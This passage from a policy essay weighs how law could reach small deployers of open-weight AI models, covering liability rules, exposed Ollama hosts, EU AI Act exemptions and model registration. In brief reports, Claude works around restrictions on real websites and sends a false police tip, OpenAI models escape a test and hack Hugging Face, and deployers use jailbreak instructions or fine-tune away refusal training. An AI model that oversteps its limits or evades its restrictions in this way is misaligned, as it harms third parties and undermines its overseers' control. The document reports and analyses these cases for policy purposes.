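A rich company could also set up its own subsidiary with $1 million. If every company had to take full care, this would save it $10,000 a year. If small companies were allowed to take light care, it would save $12,000, because the subsidiary could comply for $8,000 while the parent would have to spend $20,000. The lower standard therefore makes setting up a subsidiary more attractive, although it also leads the subsidiary to take light care instead of none. Ganuza and Gomez concede in their original paper that their rule does not work when companies can manipulate their assets, such as through outsourcing or thinly funded subsidiaries.

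Ganuza and Gomez later found that softer standards can have the opposite effect. In *Soft Negligence Standards and the Strategic Choice of Firm Size* (2011), companies choose their own assets, and lower standards encourage them to be larger. The two findings are compatible if the lower standard applies to every company. When light care is enough for all, the parent pays $8,000 with or without the subsidiary, so it gains nothing from having one. A lower standard that applies only to small companies gives them a reason to stay small, as do the French rules that begin at 50 employees.

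### Two rules that already scale

American law already adjusts some safety duties to an organisation's means. The HIPAA Security Rule, which protects patients' electronic records, covers most health-care providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. The start-up would have to follow the rule if it built a chatbot for a hospital, but generally not if it sold one directly to the public.

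According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), an organisation choosing its security measures must consider four factors:

- its size, complexity and capabilities;
- its technical infrastructure and security capabilities;
- the cost of the measures;
- the probability and seriousness of the risks.

The first two factors concern the organisation's resources and expertise, while the last two resemble Hand's formula. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, has the same clause on size and capabilities.

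The rule also marks some measures as "addressable", such as encrypting stored records. Interhack's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a copy of the government's own assessment, explains that an organisation can adopt an addressable measure, use an alternative, or do nothing if the measure is unreasonable for it and it can still meet the general standard. Every organisation must first analyse its risks, because it needs that analysis to choose sensibly.

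Compliance has been poor. When the Department of Health and Human Services audited 166 health-care organisations and 41 contractors in 2016 and 2017, it found that only 14 per cent of the organisations and 17 per cent of the contractors were substantially meeting the duty to analyse their risks. The audits had no comparison group, so we can't tell from them whether a uniform rule would have done better. But in January 2025 the department proposed to make nearly all the addressable measures compulsory, partly because some organisations had treated them as optional.

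A flexible duty seems to suit organisations that can judge their own risks, which small ones are often the least able to do. The hospital group could apply the four factors well, but two founders who don't know what could go wrong may honestly conclude that they need to do very little.

The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires less judgement from small companies than from large ones. It covers financial businesses other than banks, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. All of them need a security programme suited to their size and complexity, but since 2021 the rule has exempted companies that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers from written risk assessments, regular penetration tests, written incident response plans and annual reports to the board. These companies must still put a qualified person in charge, control access to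 the data and encrypt it.

This exemption depends on how many people a failure could affect, so a two-person company with 50,000 customers does not qualify. A similar rule for AI agents would need to count people besides customers, because the hobbyist has no customers, but his agent can reach anyone with an email address.

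## Who runs open-weight models, and how safely?

The harm a small deployer can do depends partly on how capable a model it can get without anyone's permission. By late 2026, a small deployer could download a model about as good as the best one on sale a few months earlier.

### A few months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release date of each major open-weight model with the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December, 175 days after a closed model first reached its score. Several earlier flagship models had also trailed by two to six months at release.

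Epoch AI used a different index and found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Both results may understate how far open models lag. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

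The gap between open and closed models matters most for abilities that criminals could use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the institute's US counterpart, CAISI, likewise put the model about four months behind on cybersecurity and six months behind overall.

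AISI cautions that open models may take longer to catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made unusually large advances in hacking ability. Later tests support that caution. A joint test by the two institutes found Moonshot's Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

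AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Companies that defend computer networks can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and fewer safeguards. A six-month gap leaves little time for a hospital that updates its software slowly.

### Mostly from China

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, while the best American models remain closed. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family, and American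 models had 723 million.

American open models increasingly start from Chinese ones. Hugging Face found that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters published in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise adapted from Chinese models, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (*过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 2026). So a deployer that chooses an American supplier may still be running a model that a Chinese laboratory trained.

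Many of these models also took little compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, just over half the European Union's threshold and about 6 per cent of California's. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Grok 4, a closed model that xAI released six months earlier. Grok 4 took perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That figure is speculative, but the gap would be wide even if it were far off. A compute threshold can therefore cover Grok 4 and miss Kimi K2.5, a model of similar ability that anyone can download.

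### What a small actor can run

A model's size determines what hardware it needs, because its parameters have to fit in a computer's memory. People often compress the parameters to 4 bits (half a byte) each, with some loss of accuracy. A model with 8 billion parameters then takes about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. Kimi K3, the largest Chinese open model of early to mid 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters and would take about 1.4 terabytes. Serving it takes at least 64 specialised chips, according to NeuronFeed, so neither the hobbyist nor the two-person health start-up could run it on their own equipment.

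Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the best models for each kind of hardware on one index. The best open model overall was three points behind the leading closed model, the best that fits on one server was ten points behind, and the best for a single chip was 23 points behind. A hobbyist at home is therefore further behind the frontier than comparisons of flagship models suggest, although a home computer in 2026 can run models that would have needed a server a few years earlier.

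A small actor can also rent access to large open-weight models from hosting companies, which run them on their own machines and charge for each request. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at list prices, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Renting gives a start-up access to the strongest open models for very little money, but the hosting company can see the traffic and close the account, a check that is missing when the start-up runs a model privately.

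### Who uses them

Downloads are the easiest measure of use, but a poor one. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model. A large company, however, may download a model once and copy it to thousands of machines. Lambert and Brand still found that downloads followed the same trends as other usage data.

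Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, account for about three-quarters of downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. 华尔街见闻 reports that in Hugging Face's own figures, which include simple programs for searching and sorting text, models below 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads and those above 100 billion for 1 per cent.

However, large models do much of the paid work. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many models. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from China. These figures leave out businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they overstate open models' share of the whole market.

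Companies of every size use open-weight models. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their software. Of these, 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed models, and half used both. Among those using open models, 51 per cent had put them into a finished product, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. The share who had put closed models into a product rose from 54 per cent at small businesses to 73 per cent at large enterprises, while the share for open models stayed between 53 and 57 per cent.

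SlashData infers that money and in-house expertise are not the main obstacle to using open models, since large companies have more of both and do hardly any better. The difficulties developers named most often were infrastructure costs, security and compliance, maintenance, and complex deployment. In Mozilla's breakdown of the survey, 22 per cent named a lack of specialised support, and 18 per cent had trouble evaluating or comparing models. Developers who have trouble comparing models will probably also struggle to judge whether a model is safe.

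Hugging Face (2026) reports that more than 30 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on its site, which shows interest but not how much they deploy. Models uploaded by individuals and unaffiliated groups accounted for 39 per cent of downloads in 2025, up from 17 per cent before 2022. Many of these uploads are compressed or adapted versions of a large laboratory's model. The start-up in the invented case might therefore get its model from a stranger who has changed it, rather than directly from the laboratory.

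Hugging Face's figures do not separate hospitals from other organisations. Hospitals have reason to be interested in open-weight models, because a model on their own servers sends no patient data to its developer. Mozilla found that cost and privacy were developers' top reasons for choosing a model. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including AISI's own. Mozilla's examples of other users include a Māori broadcaster building speech models and East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Many deployers are small because they serve people whom large companies have little commercial reason to serve.

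### 175,000 exposed computers

The best evidence of how carefully people run these models comes from scans of the internet. Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own computer. By default, only that computer can reach the model. Changing one setting opens the model to the whole internet, and anyone who finds it can use it unless the owner adds a password.

For *Silent Brothers*, the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys searched for computers that run open-weight models and can be reached online. Over 293 days they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. About 36 per cent of the hosts appeared only once. About 23,000, or 13 per cent, appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76 per cent of the observations.

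Thirty-two per cent of the hosts were on the largest cloud platforms, and another 32 per cent were on telecom or residential networks. They ran a narrow range of models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common families, and 8 to 14 billion parameters was the most common size. Most of these hosts therefore ran models much less capable than the ones that worry AISI.

Just over 48 per cent of the hosts advertised "tool calling", the ability to use other software for tasks such as running code or searching files. SentinelLABS considers tool calling on hosts without passwords the most serious risk it found, because a stranger could make the model act as well as write. If the model can search a company's documents, for example, the stranger could ask it for passwords stored there.

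Strangers could also use the hosts to write spam or phishing messages, with the owners paying for the electricity. Attackers could make their traffic appear to come from an ordinary household, which websites tend to trust. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts using standard instructions designed to remove the model's restrictions, though it could see only some of the instructions in use.

### What a scan cannot show

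The scan does not identify who owns the hosts. A cloud computer could belong to a bank, a student or a start-up, and a home connection could serve a hobbyist or a small business. SentinelLABS could not even classify the network for 16 to 19 per cent of the hosts, depending on the method, which will matter for any rule that depends on finding the deployer.

The scan found that strangers could reach these models, but it did not measure how often they used them, what they did with them or whether anyone was harmed. In Ollama, the model writes a request for a tool and a separate program carries it out. A host can advertise tool calling without being connected to a program that does anything dangerous, so the share of hosts that could run code or open files is probably below the 48 per cent that advertise tool calling.

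The total of 175,108 accumulated over almost ten months, so it is much larger than the number exposed at any one time. Home internet addresses often change, so the same machine may have been counted more than once. Some hosts may have been decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers.

An earlier study, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), shows how much such details matter. It found 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025. More than half were on one of Amazon's networks, and most of those appeared to be running dozens of unrelated services, as decoys typically do. After Censys removed hosts running more than 45 services, about 10,600 remained. Censys sent these two harmless questions, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Several of the replies described a system meant to help with mental health, the kind of sensitive use that the health start-up might offer.

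The scans also can't show what share of deployers are careless, because they miss anyone who keeps Ollama's default setting and any company that runs its models behind a firewall. Finding 10,600 exposed hosts would suggest that carelessness is common if 200,000 people run Ollama, but rare if 10 million do. Even 1,500 open models could be useful to criminals, but we can infer little from that number about the typical small deployer.

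### Safeguards that do not last

An exposed model is more dangerous if it will comply with any request. Developers cannot recall published weights, and fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal training, which may be fairly weak to begin with. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but this hardly affected the tests. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks in the joint evaluation.

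Modifying a model can also weaken its safeguards by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless customer-service conversations may make it more willing to answer dangerous questions without noticing. To catch this, the company would have to retest the model after every change, which many small modifiers don't know how to do.

### Do small deployers do worse?

Well-resourced companies have failures too. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one incident in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia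 police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face earlier that year. Few deployers know more about AI than OpenAI and Anthropic, so expertise and money do not prevent every accident. But comparing them with small deployers is unfair, because laboratories test unusually capable models and deliberately give them difficult tasks, which creates risks that a shop with a chatbot doesn't face. Anthropic also eventually found its failures, published them and changed its practice, whereas the hobbyist might never know if his agent sent a false tip to the police.

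That difference also affects which incidents become public. Large companies have monitoring teams and are prominent enough that journalists report their accidents. Small deployers have less monitoring and press coverage, and the owner of an exposed host may be impossible to identify. Counting published incidents would therefore overstate the danger of large companies relative to small ones.

SentinelLABS and Censys counted exposed computers, while SlashData and Mozilla asked developers what they use. None compared how often small and large deployers cause harm. That comparison would require data on the number of deployers of each size and how much they use their models, as well as a way of finding accidents that works equally well for both groups.

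It would also have to decide what "worse" means. Suppose 1,000 small deployers have 50 users each, and each deployer has a 2 per cent chance in a year of an accident that harms all its users. Ten large deployers have 500,000 users each and a 1 per cent chance of such an accident. A customer of a small deployer faces twice the risk, but the small deployers harm 1,000 people a year on average and the large ones 50,000. A regulator who wanted to protect each customer equally would be stricter with the small deployers, while one who wanted to prevent the most harm would start with the large ones. The calculation leaves out harm to people who aren't users.

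The exposed hosts suggest that some failures come more from a lack of knowledge than a lack of money. An owner who has opened Ollama to the internet can close it for free by changing the same setting, but a large budget would not help an owner who did not know the setting mattered.

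## Which rules can reach a small actor with an open-weight model?

To make exposed models safer, a regulator can put duties on the developer that trained the model, the modifier that changed it, or the companies that distribute models and the software for running them, as well as on the models' owners. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compare three policies for modified models. Governments can regulate modifiers directly, require the original developer to reduce the risks of later modification, or pass no new rules and instead clarify how tort law applies to modifiers or publish voluntary guidance.

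Williams and colleagues would start with guidance. They would then have any law on powerful models require developers to account for what people who modify those models might do. Meanwhile, they want governments to investigate accidents to find out whether modified models were involved, and to regulate a small group of modifiers if the harm continues.

Williams and colleagues would regulate developers before modifiers, mainly for practical reasons. Developers of powerful models usually have money, and many already test how modification could add risk. Modifiers are far more numerous. Compliance costs would drive some small ones out of the market, and others would ignore the rules because they did not expect to be inspected. There may also be too few experts to write good safety assessments for all of them. Verifiable examples of harm from modifiers were "surprisingly scarce" in 2025, though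 Williams and colleagues think this may be because it is hard to trace harm to a modification.

Their plan works less well for published weights, and they concede that many of the developer duties they list would be impractical for open models. The table sorts those duties by what the developer can still do after publication.

| Duty on the developer | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
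| Test how modifications could add risk | Before and after release | Useful mainly before release |
| Leave a safety margin for later improvements | Possible | Possible |
| Tell modifiers about the model's limits | Directly | Only by publishing the information |
| Forbid risky modifications in the licence | Can close the account | Can sue, if it finds the modifier |
| Limit fine-tuning | Possible | Impossible |
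| Vet customers | Possible | Fails once somebody reposts the weights |
| Watch for misuse | Possible | Impossible |

### Testing before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still be required to leave a safety margin for later modification. Suppose a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete half of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and modification typically adds ten percentage points to its score. A developer that hosts the model could release it at 45 per cent and restrict fine-tuning, but one that publishes the weights cannot restrict fine-tuning, so it should treat any score above 40 per cent as too dangerous.

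The hypothetical low-revenue laboratory has the expertise to run these tests but may not have the money for weeks of outside evaluation. A government institute could test the model for free before the weights are public.

Testing before release also needs a rule for what happens when a model fails. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly, and proposes tiers of release based on how safe the developer has shown the model to be. A middle tier might let approved researchers study the model on the developer's own computers.

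AI companies disagree about how far such rules should go. An industry letter asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" (ComplexDiscovery), and more than 270 organisations had signed it by August 2026 (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*). Anthropic was not an early signatory, and critics accused it of wanting a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed (dri.es, *Responsibility follows control*).

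In the United States, a power to stop publication would also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends free-speech protections in any licensing system. Courts usually expect a licensing system for speech to have clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt judicial review. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) concludes that effective regulation can survive such challenges if lawmakers draft it carefully. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

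### Europe's exemption for open source

The European Union already regulates developers that publish weights, but lightly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk, so the rules cover many ordinary models.

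Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Of these duties, only the copyright policy and the data summary apply to open-source developers, on the reasoning that publishing the weights, the architecture and instructions for use already makes a model transparent. These two remaining duties do little to make a model safe.

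The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers must meet the full set of duties however little they earn. For other models, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A developer is disqualified if the licence bans commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. The developer also can't charge for access, or demand personal data except for security.

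The European Commission allows licence terms that proportionately restrict uses that seriously threaten public safety, and it lets developers verify users before they download a model. Verification gives little protection, because the licence must let every verified user pass the model on.

Many developers on Hugging Face may not meet the conditions for the exemption. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) cites earlier research in which only 37.8 per cent of the site's models declared a machine-readable licence. Its search of more than 4.2 million pages describing models, data sets and applications found 1,394 relevant mentions of the AI Act. Most were short statements about compliance or responsibility, and some passed the responsibility to users. A developer can comply without mentioning the Act, so these mentions do not show how many break the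 rules.

The exemption can also leave small deployers without information they need. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that, under the rules for high-risk systems, a company that builds an agent on someone else's model has to obtain the model's documentation and allow for its known limitations. If the developer is exempt, the company may get only what the developer publishes, which must at least cover the model's capabilities and limitations. A start-up may then have to do some of the investigation itself, even though it knows much less than the expert laboratory that developed the model.

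Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to recall a model from the market, though a recall cannot reach copies of open weights.

### Modifiers and the one-third rule

The AI Act does not define how much someone must change a model before becoming responsible for the result. The Commission says this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. It chose a proportion because the same change takes more compute on a larger model.

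A modifier that crosses this threshold usually has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also has to notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models.

The European Commission expects modifiers to cross the line only in "exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model described earlier, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so a modifier would need more than 1.9 × 10²⁴ to cross the line. Typical fine-tuning uses under one per cent of the original computation, which here would be less than 5.8 × 10²². The $200 experiment that stripped the refusal training from a Llama model would not come close either. The rule misses this kind of change because it measures how much computation the modifier used, regardless of the effect on safety.

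If modifiers neither know nor can estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines set the threshold for responsibility at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The resulting threshold can be oddly low. If nobody could estimate the compute behind Kimi K2.5 and it did not count as a systemic-risk model, its modifiers would become responsible at 3.3 × 10²² operations, about 0.6 per cent of the model's estimated total. Modifiers therefore have an interest in developers publishing their compute.

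A rule could instead depend on the kind of modification. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that would treat minor fine-tuning and new instructions as insubstantial, and major fine-tuning, training on human feedback and the removal of safeguards as substantial. The proposal would cover the Llama experiment, but someone would have to decide where minor fine-tuning ends and major fine-tuning begins.

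Williams and colleagues sketch another test, under which a modifier would have duties only if the law already regulated the original model and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to expect unacceptable risk. The modifier would then have to register and either show that the risk had not become unacceptable or add safeguards. This test avoids burdening people who make harmless changes. However, a company that weakened the safeguards by accident might have no duties, because it had no reason to expect the added risk.

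The AI Act has a separate, postponed rule for systems in high-risk uses. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system takes over the provider's duties, though retraining does not count if the original provider planned for it in its assessment (*One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, 2026). The documentation is a realistic demand on a small company because, according to *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a deployer in this position has to document only what it controls, such as its fine-tuning data and the documents its system searches.

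### Minimum duties for every deployer

None of these rules covers the hobbyist, who trains nothing. *Beyond Training* compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to running a model. A legislature could fill this gap with a short list of precautions that depend on what the deployer's system does:

- Anyone whose model is reachable from the internet would require a password.
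- Anyone whose agent can send messages, run code or move money would limit it to a list of permitted actions, cap its spending and keep a log.
- Anyone offering health advice to the public would have a clinician check a sample of answers before launch, and would direct users to a doctor before they change a prescription.

Well-resourced deployers would have to do more, such as paying for outside tests and having staff monitor the system every day. These extra duties should treat money and expertise separately. Revenue is a reasonable trigger for outside audits because they mostly take money, but three former safety researchers with no revenue could test their own system, since that mostly takes skill.

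The minimum should be specific because small organisations often judge their own risks badly, as the audits under the American health-privacy rule found. A rule such as "require a password" takes no judgement to follow, and it is cheap enough that a company with few assets might obey it. Courts could still demand more than the minimum.

Enforcement is the main weakness, because internet scans often cannot identify who owns an exposed model and miss models that run offline. Regulators could work through internet providers, which know their customers. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, already sends network operators reports of vulnerable machines, and a provider could forward a warning without revealing the customer's name. These warnings would help careless users but would not stop criminals who hide.

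Several American senators want both the makers and the users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when somebody misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The threat of prosecution might deter a criminal deployer whom the police could identify, but it would do little to influence a hobbyist who did not know that strangers could use his agent.

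### Rules for particular sectors

Sector rules depend on the business a deployer is in. A health regulator knows what bad medical advice does to patients, already has inspectors, and can take a product off the market. If the start-up intended its chatbot to diagnose or treat illness, medical-device law in many countries would require evidence that it was safe before the start-up could sell it, even if the company had only two founders. The start-up might avoid this by marketing the chatbot as a source of general "wellness" information. A regulator can respond by looking at what users ask it.

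A hobbyist belongs to no regulated sector, but sector rules can still protect the people his agent might harm. Since 2019, European banks have had to ask for two independent proofs of identity for most online payments. An agent that stole a password from an email account would normally also need the victim's phone or fingerprint to make a payment. This protection works even when nobody can find the agent's owner, but it covers only targets a regulator already supervises.

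### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will then be liable for injuries that a defect causes, even if it was careful (ActuIA's *Agents IA*, 2026) and whatever its size.

The start-up would therefore have to compensate a customer injured by its defective chatbot, even if the defect came from the free model inside it. The laboratory might owe nothing, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. An American court would be more likely to ask whether the laboratory could reasonably rely on the start-up to warn customers. The European rule is simpler for the victim, but a judgment against two founders with few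 assets may be worth little unless they are insured.

The directive also does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not help the stranger whose bank account the hobbyist's agent empties, because the stranger has only lost money and the hobbyist has sold no product.

For such a loss, the victim would have to sue under ordinary national law and usually prove fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make that easier but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for new legislation in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* European lawmakers were still split over reviving the rules in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

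### Model hubs, cloud companies and makers of tools

Millions of people may run open-weight models, but most get them from a few websites and run them with a few programs. These intermediaries are easier to find than deployers.

A hub such as Hugging Face could refuse models that lack a licence or a description of their risks, and remove models that fail a safety test. The European guidelines do not require this, because they hold the uploader responsible, not the hosting site. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues propose automatic checks like the alerts that GitHub, a code-sharing site, sends when a project uses a component with a known security flaw. Relying on users to report violations has not worked well. One person opened ten of the 15 discussions on Hugging Face that alleged a violation of the AI Act, and other users reported that person as spam in three of them.

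A writer in Tech Policy Press would go further and outlaw open-weight models that fail a safety assessment. Bad actors would still have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American ban could reach. This argument is most convincing for models as large as Kimi K3, which few people could run without a cloud company. A model small enough for a home computer fits on a memory stick, so once it is public, people can share it without a platform. Platforms and cloud companies can therefore do more to control the most capable open models than the ones people run at home.

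Rules can reach home users through the makers of the software they use to run models. Programs like Ollama already keep a model private by default. A rule could also require them to create a password automatically whenever an owner opens the model to the internet, and to keep code execution and email switched off until the owner enables each one. The developer would do the work once, and the protections would reach people who have never heard of the law. An owner could still remove them, and programmers could publish a version without them, but either would take a deliberate choice.

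The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, including AI systems, to sell them with secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities. Most of these duties begin in December 2027. The Act does not cover free software developed outside commercial activity, so it may not apply to some of the tools hobbyists use.

The Cyber Resilience Act creates a lighter role, the open-source steward, for free software that companies rely on. A steward is an organisation, such as a non-profit foundation, that supports a free program over the long term without selling it. It must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but the authorities cannot fine it. This role suits a foundation that maintains a program for running models, but whether it could apply to the weights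 themselves is less clear. A steward can send a security fix to people who update their software, but it has no comparable way to repair a model that thousands of people have copied and changed.

### Registering models and agents

Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments cannot regulate what they can't see. In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's compute, training data, test results and known risks, without having to meet any safety standard. Companies that buy models would have to check that they are registered, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work. This would give foreign developers a reason to register, since they would otherwise lose customers. The government could also suspend a registration if it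 discovered a serious danger, and buyers would then have to stop using the model.

A duty to check the register would suit the health start-up, because checking takes a few minutes and no expertise. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check when it downloads an open-weight model for internal use. Such a rule would influence companies that want to obey the law, and a hospital would probably stop using a suspended model. Suspension would not disable the hobbyist's copy, because his computer never contacts the developer. Hadfield's proposed threshold also began just above the largest model of 2023, so many of the models that small actors use would not be registered.

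Hadfield also proposes registering autonomous agents and giving them identification. A website could then turn away unidentified agents, and a victim could find out who was responsible for a registered one. But the hobbyist might never register, and his agent might use a web browser well enough to look like a person. Registration would therefore work best for services that already check who their users are, such as banks.

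### Strong models for vetted users only

A company that hosts a model can limit the model's most dangerous abilities to customers it has vetted. It might let a hospital's security team search for software vulnerabilities but refuse the same request from an anonymous account. Even for hosted models, vetting can be difficult. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

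Anthropic could turn its models off, which no developer can do with published weights. Vetting a hosted model therefore delays wider access only until an open-weight model reaches similar ability. For hacking, that has recently taken about four to seven months. Companies can use the delay to fix their software, but it helps less with an ability that has no quick defence, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon.

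### Foreign laboratories

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so a duty that only American or European developers obey would still leave small deployers with many untested models. The AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. But it is difficult to fine a developer with no office or customers in Europe, and the open-source exemption removes the developer's duty to appoint a representative there.

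A foreign laboratory can state clearly that nobody may use its model in the European Union. If a company then builds the model into a system it sells there, the Commission's guidelines make that company responsible for the model. A two-person start-up could have to write a copyright policy and summarise training data it had never seen. The rule closes a loophole but may burden the company least able to comply, so a start-up would be wise to choose another model.

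Governments have considered restricting the models themselves. In July 2026, Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* called it almost certain that the Trump administration would add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, while Beijing was considering limits on the export of open weights. Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese models because it would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. A ban on using them could also push deployers towards copies with the name removed, making it harder to know which models they were running. Testing foreign models and publishing the results would at least let hospitals and hubs avoid dangerous ones.

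### The cost to open research

Many of the people these rules would affect make AI safer. Williams and colleagues note that modifiers find safety problems and develop solutions, and some of that work requires removing a model's safeguards. A rule that made every such change an offence would stop this research along with the abuse. Brookings points out that open weights also let anyone build specialised software around a model, while companies with closed models build only a few such products.

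The AI Act exempts some of this work, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they are placed on the market. When the Commission set the 10²³ threshold, it also disregarded examples of smaller models that universities and non-profits had trained for research, because it did not think those models represented the ones the Act should cover. Even so, the Act may already be discouraging some developers from keeping old models available. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a notice retiring versions 2.0 and 2.1 of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements.

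A research exemption should depend on what somebody does with a modified model. A student who removes a model's refusals on an isolated computer endangers few people. If she publishes the altered weights, strangers can use them, so it makes sense to hold her to the same testing duty as the laboratory. A free government testing service would help her even more than it would help the laboratory, because she probably has no budget.

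### The four cases under four designs

To compare the designs, suppose the laboratory's model is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities but took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below both the European and Californian compute thresholds. The hospital group has $1 billion in revenue, and the other three actors are small.

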